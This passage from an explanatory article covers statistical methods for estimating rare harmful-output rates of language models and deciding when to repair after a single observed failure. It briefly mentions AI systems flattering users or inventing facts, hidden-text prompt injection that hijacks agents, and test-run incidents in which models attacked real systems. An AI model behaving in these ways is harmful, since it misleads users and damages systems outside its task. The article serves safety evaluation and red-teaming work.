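| 10 | 26% | 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 3% | about 0 | 37% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 0 | 0.004% | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 0 | about 0 | 0.005% | 90% |

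Ten safe reruns are about 1,000 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 50%, so they distinguish those two rates well. But they are almost equally likely at 0.1% and 0.001%. It takes about 3,000 reruns, all safe, to get a result that is 20 times as likely at 0.001% as at 0.1%.

The first failure makes this even harder, because it was 100 times as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.001%. If the two rates were equally common among the prompts and the tester found the failure on a single random sample, the tester would need about 4,650 reruns, all safe, to return to even odds between the two rates.

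### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Measuring a small failure rate precisely takes more runs than ruling out a large one. When the failure rate p is small, the standard error after n runs is about √(p/n). Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million would take about ten million runs.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reduces the number of runs needed for arithmetic word problems whose numbers can vary. On one type of problem, about 82% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came from certain input values, such as those that required multiplying 35 by 43. Sampling such inputs more often reduced the number of runs by a factor of up to 156. However, this method estimates the average failure rate μ over many inputs. When the prompt is fixed, a tester has to find the rare answers in some other way.

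#### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues estimated most of their very low failure rates with importance sampling. The tester needs the model's weights, a judge, and a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They draw samples from the modified version, and give each harmful one a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. Then

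estimate of p = sum of the weights of the harmful samples / number of samples

An answer that the modified version gives 1,000 times as often as the original gets a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is right on average. Suppose the tester draws 500 samples from the modified version, 100 are harmful, and their average weight is 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.01%. At that rate, 500 samples from the original would include no failures 95% of the time.

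Angell and colleagues report that the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. On most requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. They also used the method to estimate how often two models flattered users or invented facts, and it helped most when the behavior was rare. But they left out requests that produced no failures in 10,000 ordinary samples, so these comparisons can't confirm the method's smallest estimates, such as one in eight million.

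The estimates become erratic if the modified version fails in different ways from the original. If it rarely gives the kind of harmful answer that the original gives most often, most batches will contain no such answers and their estimates will be too low. An occasional batch will contain one, and its huge weight will make that batch's estimate far too high. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing, from many candidate versions, one that keeps the estimates stable.

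Reweighting also doesn't remove the judge's false flags, which can easily outweigh the real failures when failures are this rare. The published tests cover only single answers from models that don't reason before replying. Outside testers who lack the model's weights can't use the method.

#### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

Another method also starts from a less safe variant, but blends it with the original model. For each token, the tester mixes the two models' next-token scores in a chosen proportion and samples from the result. The tester measures the failure rate for several blends that fail often, plots its logarithm against the original model's share, and extends the line to 100%. If each equal step towards the original cuts the rate tenfold, from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, and the original is two steps further on, its estimated failure rate is 0.001%.

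One test used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and requests that had not failed in 100 samples. The task was to tell which of them failed at least once in 100,000 samples. The method did as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it did better than importance sampling. This shows that it can sort requests by risk, but doesn't establish how accurate its estimates are. The straight line is only a pattern in the data, and small departures from it matter. If the last two steps in the example cut the rate fivefold instead of tenfold, the true rate would be 0.004%, four times the estimate. The line can also miss failures specific to the original model, since they don't become more common as the variant's share grows.

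#### Adding up the harmful branches

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower bound on p in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They treat all the possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token. Multiplying the model's token probabilities along a branch gives the exact probability of that partial answer. A search program follows the branches that look most likely to turn harmful. When the judge marks a partial answer as harmful, the program adds its probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch. Because p is the total probability of all harmful answers in the tree, the running total can't exceed p, even if the search misses many of them.

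For one request to Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, this method gave a lower bound on the failure rate of about four in ten million after the model had generated only 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no failures, so its lower bound was zero and its upper bound was about 5%. This comparison slightly favors the new method, because an upper bound of 5% implies only about 70 ordinary samples. Together, the two results leave a very wide range for the failure rate, from about four in ten million to one in twenty. For a request to Phi-4 at temperature 1, the lower bound was only about two or three in a hundred trillion.

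The minimum can be far below p because a harmful answer can be worded in many ways. If a harmful answer is 300 tokens long and each token has a probability of 80%, that exact text has a probability of about 10^−29, even if the prompt fails half the time. The method works much better if the answer is clearly harmful after ten tokens, since that opening has a probability of about 11%. But the judge must be right that nothing later in the answer could make it harmless. Nazeri and colleagues used a short list of forbidden words as the judge in most of their experiments. Such a list meets this condition by definition but is a crude test of harm.

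#### Predicting the number of safe samples

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict how many samples a prompt will take to produce its first unsafe output. They borrow from survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. A prompt that hasn't failed when the sampling budget runs out is like one of those patients, because we know only that its first failure would come later.

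The tester trains a program to predict this number from the text of a prompt. They then sample a second set of prompts and adjust the predictions so that, for about 90% of prompts, the actual number is at least as high as predicted. After that, predicting the number for a new prompt requires no samples from the language model. The 90% guarantee holds even if the samples from one prompt depend on each other, provided the prompts are independent draws from the same source.

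Davidov and colleagues tested this on about 30 million Llama 3.2 1B completions of 99,442 sentence openings, using an automatic toxicity classifier. Their best method stayed close to the 90% target at every budget they tried, and its predictions became more informative as the budget grew.

However, the 90% is an average over all prompts, and Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold for a selected group. A prompt that has just failed is in such a group. In the running example, a tester who predicted that every prompt would give at least 95 safe samples before its first failure would be right for 90% of prompts. But among prompts that had failed on one earlier random sample, only 15% would give 95 safe samples in a row. The method seems better suited to screening prompts in advance than to following up a failure.

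### From a failure rate to a decision

The expected number of failures is the failure rate p times the number of uses. Suppose a button in an app sends a model the same request for a bedtime story three million times a day. If one story in 100,000 is unfit for children, the company should expect 30 such stories a day, or about 11,000 a year. A tester who saw one of them and reran the prompt ten times would get ten safe stories 99.99% of the time. Even 10,000 reruns would all be safe 90% of the time.

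If p is uncertain, the tester can use an estimate of p in the same formula, but the result may average two very different possibilities. After ten safe reruns in the running example, the estimate of 0.35% implies about 3,500 failures in a million uses. The prompt will actually produce either about 1,000 failures or, with a probability of 0.5%, about 500,000, though. Most of the expected 3,500 comes from that small chance. Ten more reruns would take almost no effort and, if all were safe, would practically eliminate that chance.

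A lower bound on p can also be enough for a decision. If p is at least four in ten million, a company should expect at least 400 failures in a billion uses, and it may want to act without learning how much higher the true rate is.

Whether to measure the failure rate before making a repair also depends on how severe the failure is. Suppose a hospital tests an agent that prepares medication orders, and in one run the agent sends an order for ten times the correct dose without waiting for a pharmacist. A repair that blocks orders without a pharmacist's approval would cost $5,000. If the agent prepares 100,000 orders a year and the hospital puts the cost of such an overdose at $5 million, the repair pays for itself within a year if p is above one in 100 million. By the rule of three, showing that p is below that would take about 300 million safe reruns. The hospital could not afford enough reruns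 to justify leaving the fault in place, so it should make the repair before measuring p.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows how to use the relative harm of the two mistakes to decide how much evidence is needed. The paper considers whether to release a model, but the same rule works for a single prompt. If leaving a bad prompt unrepaired is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary repair, the tester should leave the prompt alone only when the odds that it is bad are below 1 to 100. In the running example, the odds start at 5 to 1, and nine safe reruns are enough to bring them below that threshold.

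So few answers are enough because bad prompts fail 500 times as often as good ones. The paper's examples start from even odds and compare two failure rates, one twice the other. There, a tester would need 915 safe answers to meet the same standard if the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

### Acting on one failure or measuring first

Under the US drug regulator's *Guidance for Industry*, a single well-documented report of a side effect can count as a safety signal, particularly if the effect returned when the patient took the drug again, or if it is extremely rare in people who don't take the drug. Giving the drug again is similar to rerunning a prompt. A safety signal is a reason for concern and further investigation, so the guidance supports taking one case seriously more than it supports withdrawing a product immediately.

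In March 2026, OpenAI launched a program that rewards outsiders for reporting safety problems, and for some failures the company asks for a measured rate first (OpenAI, 2026). If a report concerns hidden text that hijacks a user's agent, the attack must work at least 50% of the time. For some other harmful actions by agents, the report only has to show "plausible and material harm".

A 50% threshold is easy to check roughly. If OpenAI's staff reran an attack ten times and required at least five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 70% would pass 95% of the time, and one with a rate of 30% would pass 15% of the time. The threshold keeps staff from spending days on reports they can't reproduce, but it also excludes attacks that could do a lot of damage. An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed about 10,000 times if a million agents read the attack text.

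The best reason to measure first is that repairs take up engineers' limited time, and a change that stops one harmful answer may also make the model refuse reasonable requests. One failure can also be weak evidence that the whole model needs work. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a test of 520 prompts that has to distinguish an average failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Exactly one failure in that test multiplies the odds of the higher rate against the lower one by only about 1.5.

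Ten reruns take so little time that they are almost always worth doing. The disagreement is over whether to wait for thousands of reruns, or for access to the model's weights, before repairing the model. Waiting makes sense when the repair takes a lot of work and the harm is limited. Repairing first and measuring afterwards is better when the harm is severe and the repair takes little work and is easy to undo.

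After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic strengthened the isolation of its test environments and added monitoring, neither of which required knowing how often the models would attack real systems. It also replayed the runs and widened its search to about 481 million records, which found no further cases of similar severity. The wider search was worthwhile because the original one had missed a set of runs with internet access, including the fourth incident.

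A developer who makes a repair before measuring the failure rate should keep the old version for testing, since safe reruns on the new version may only mean that the prompt rarely failed to begin with. If the prompt failed on 0.1% of samples before the repair, the developer would need about 3,000 safe reruns on the new version to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.
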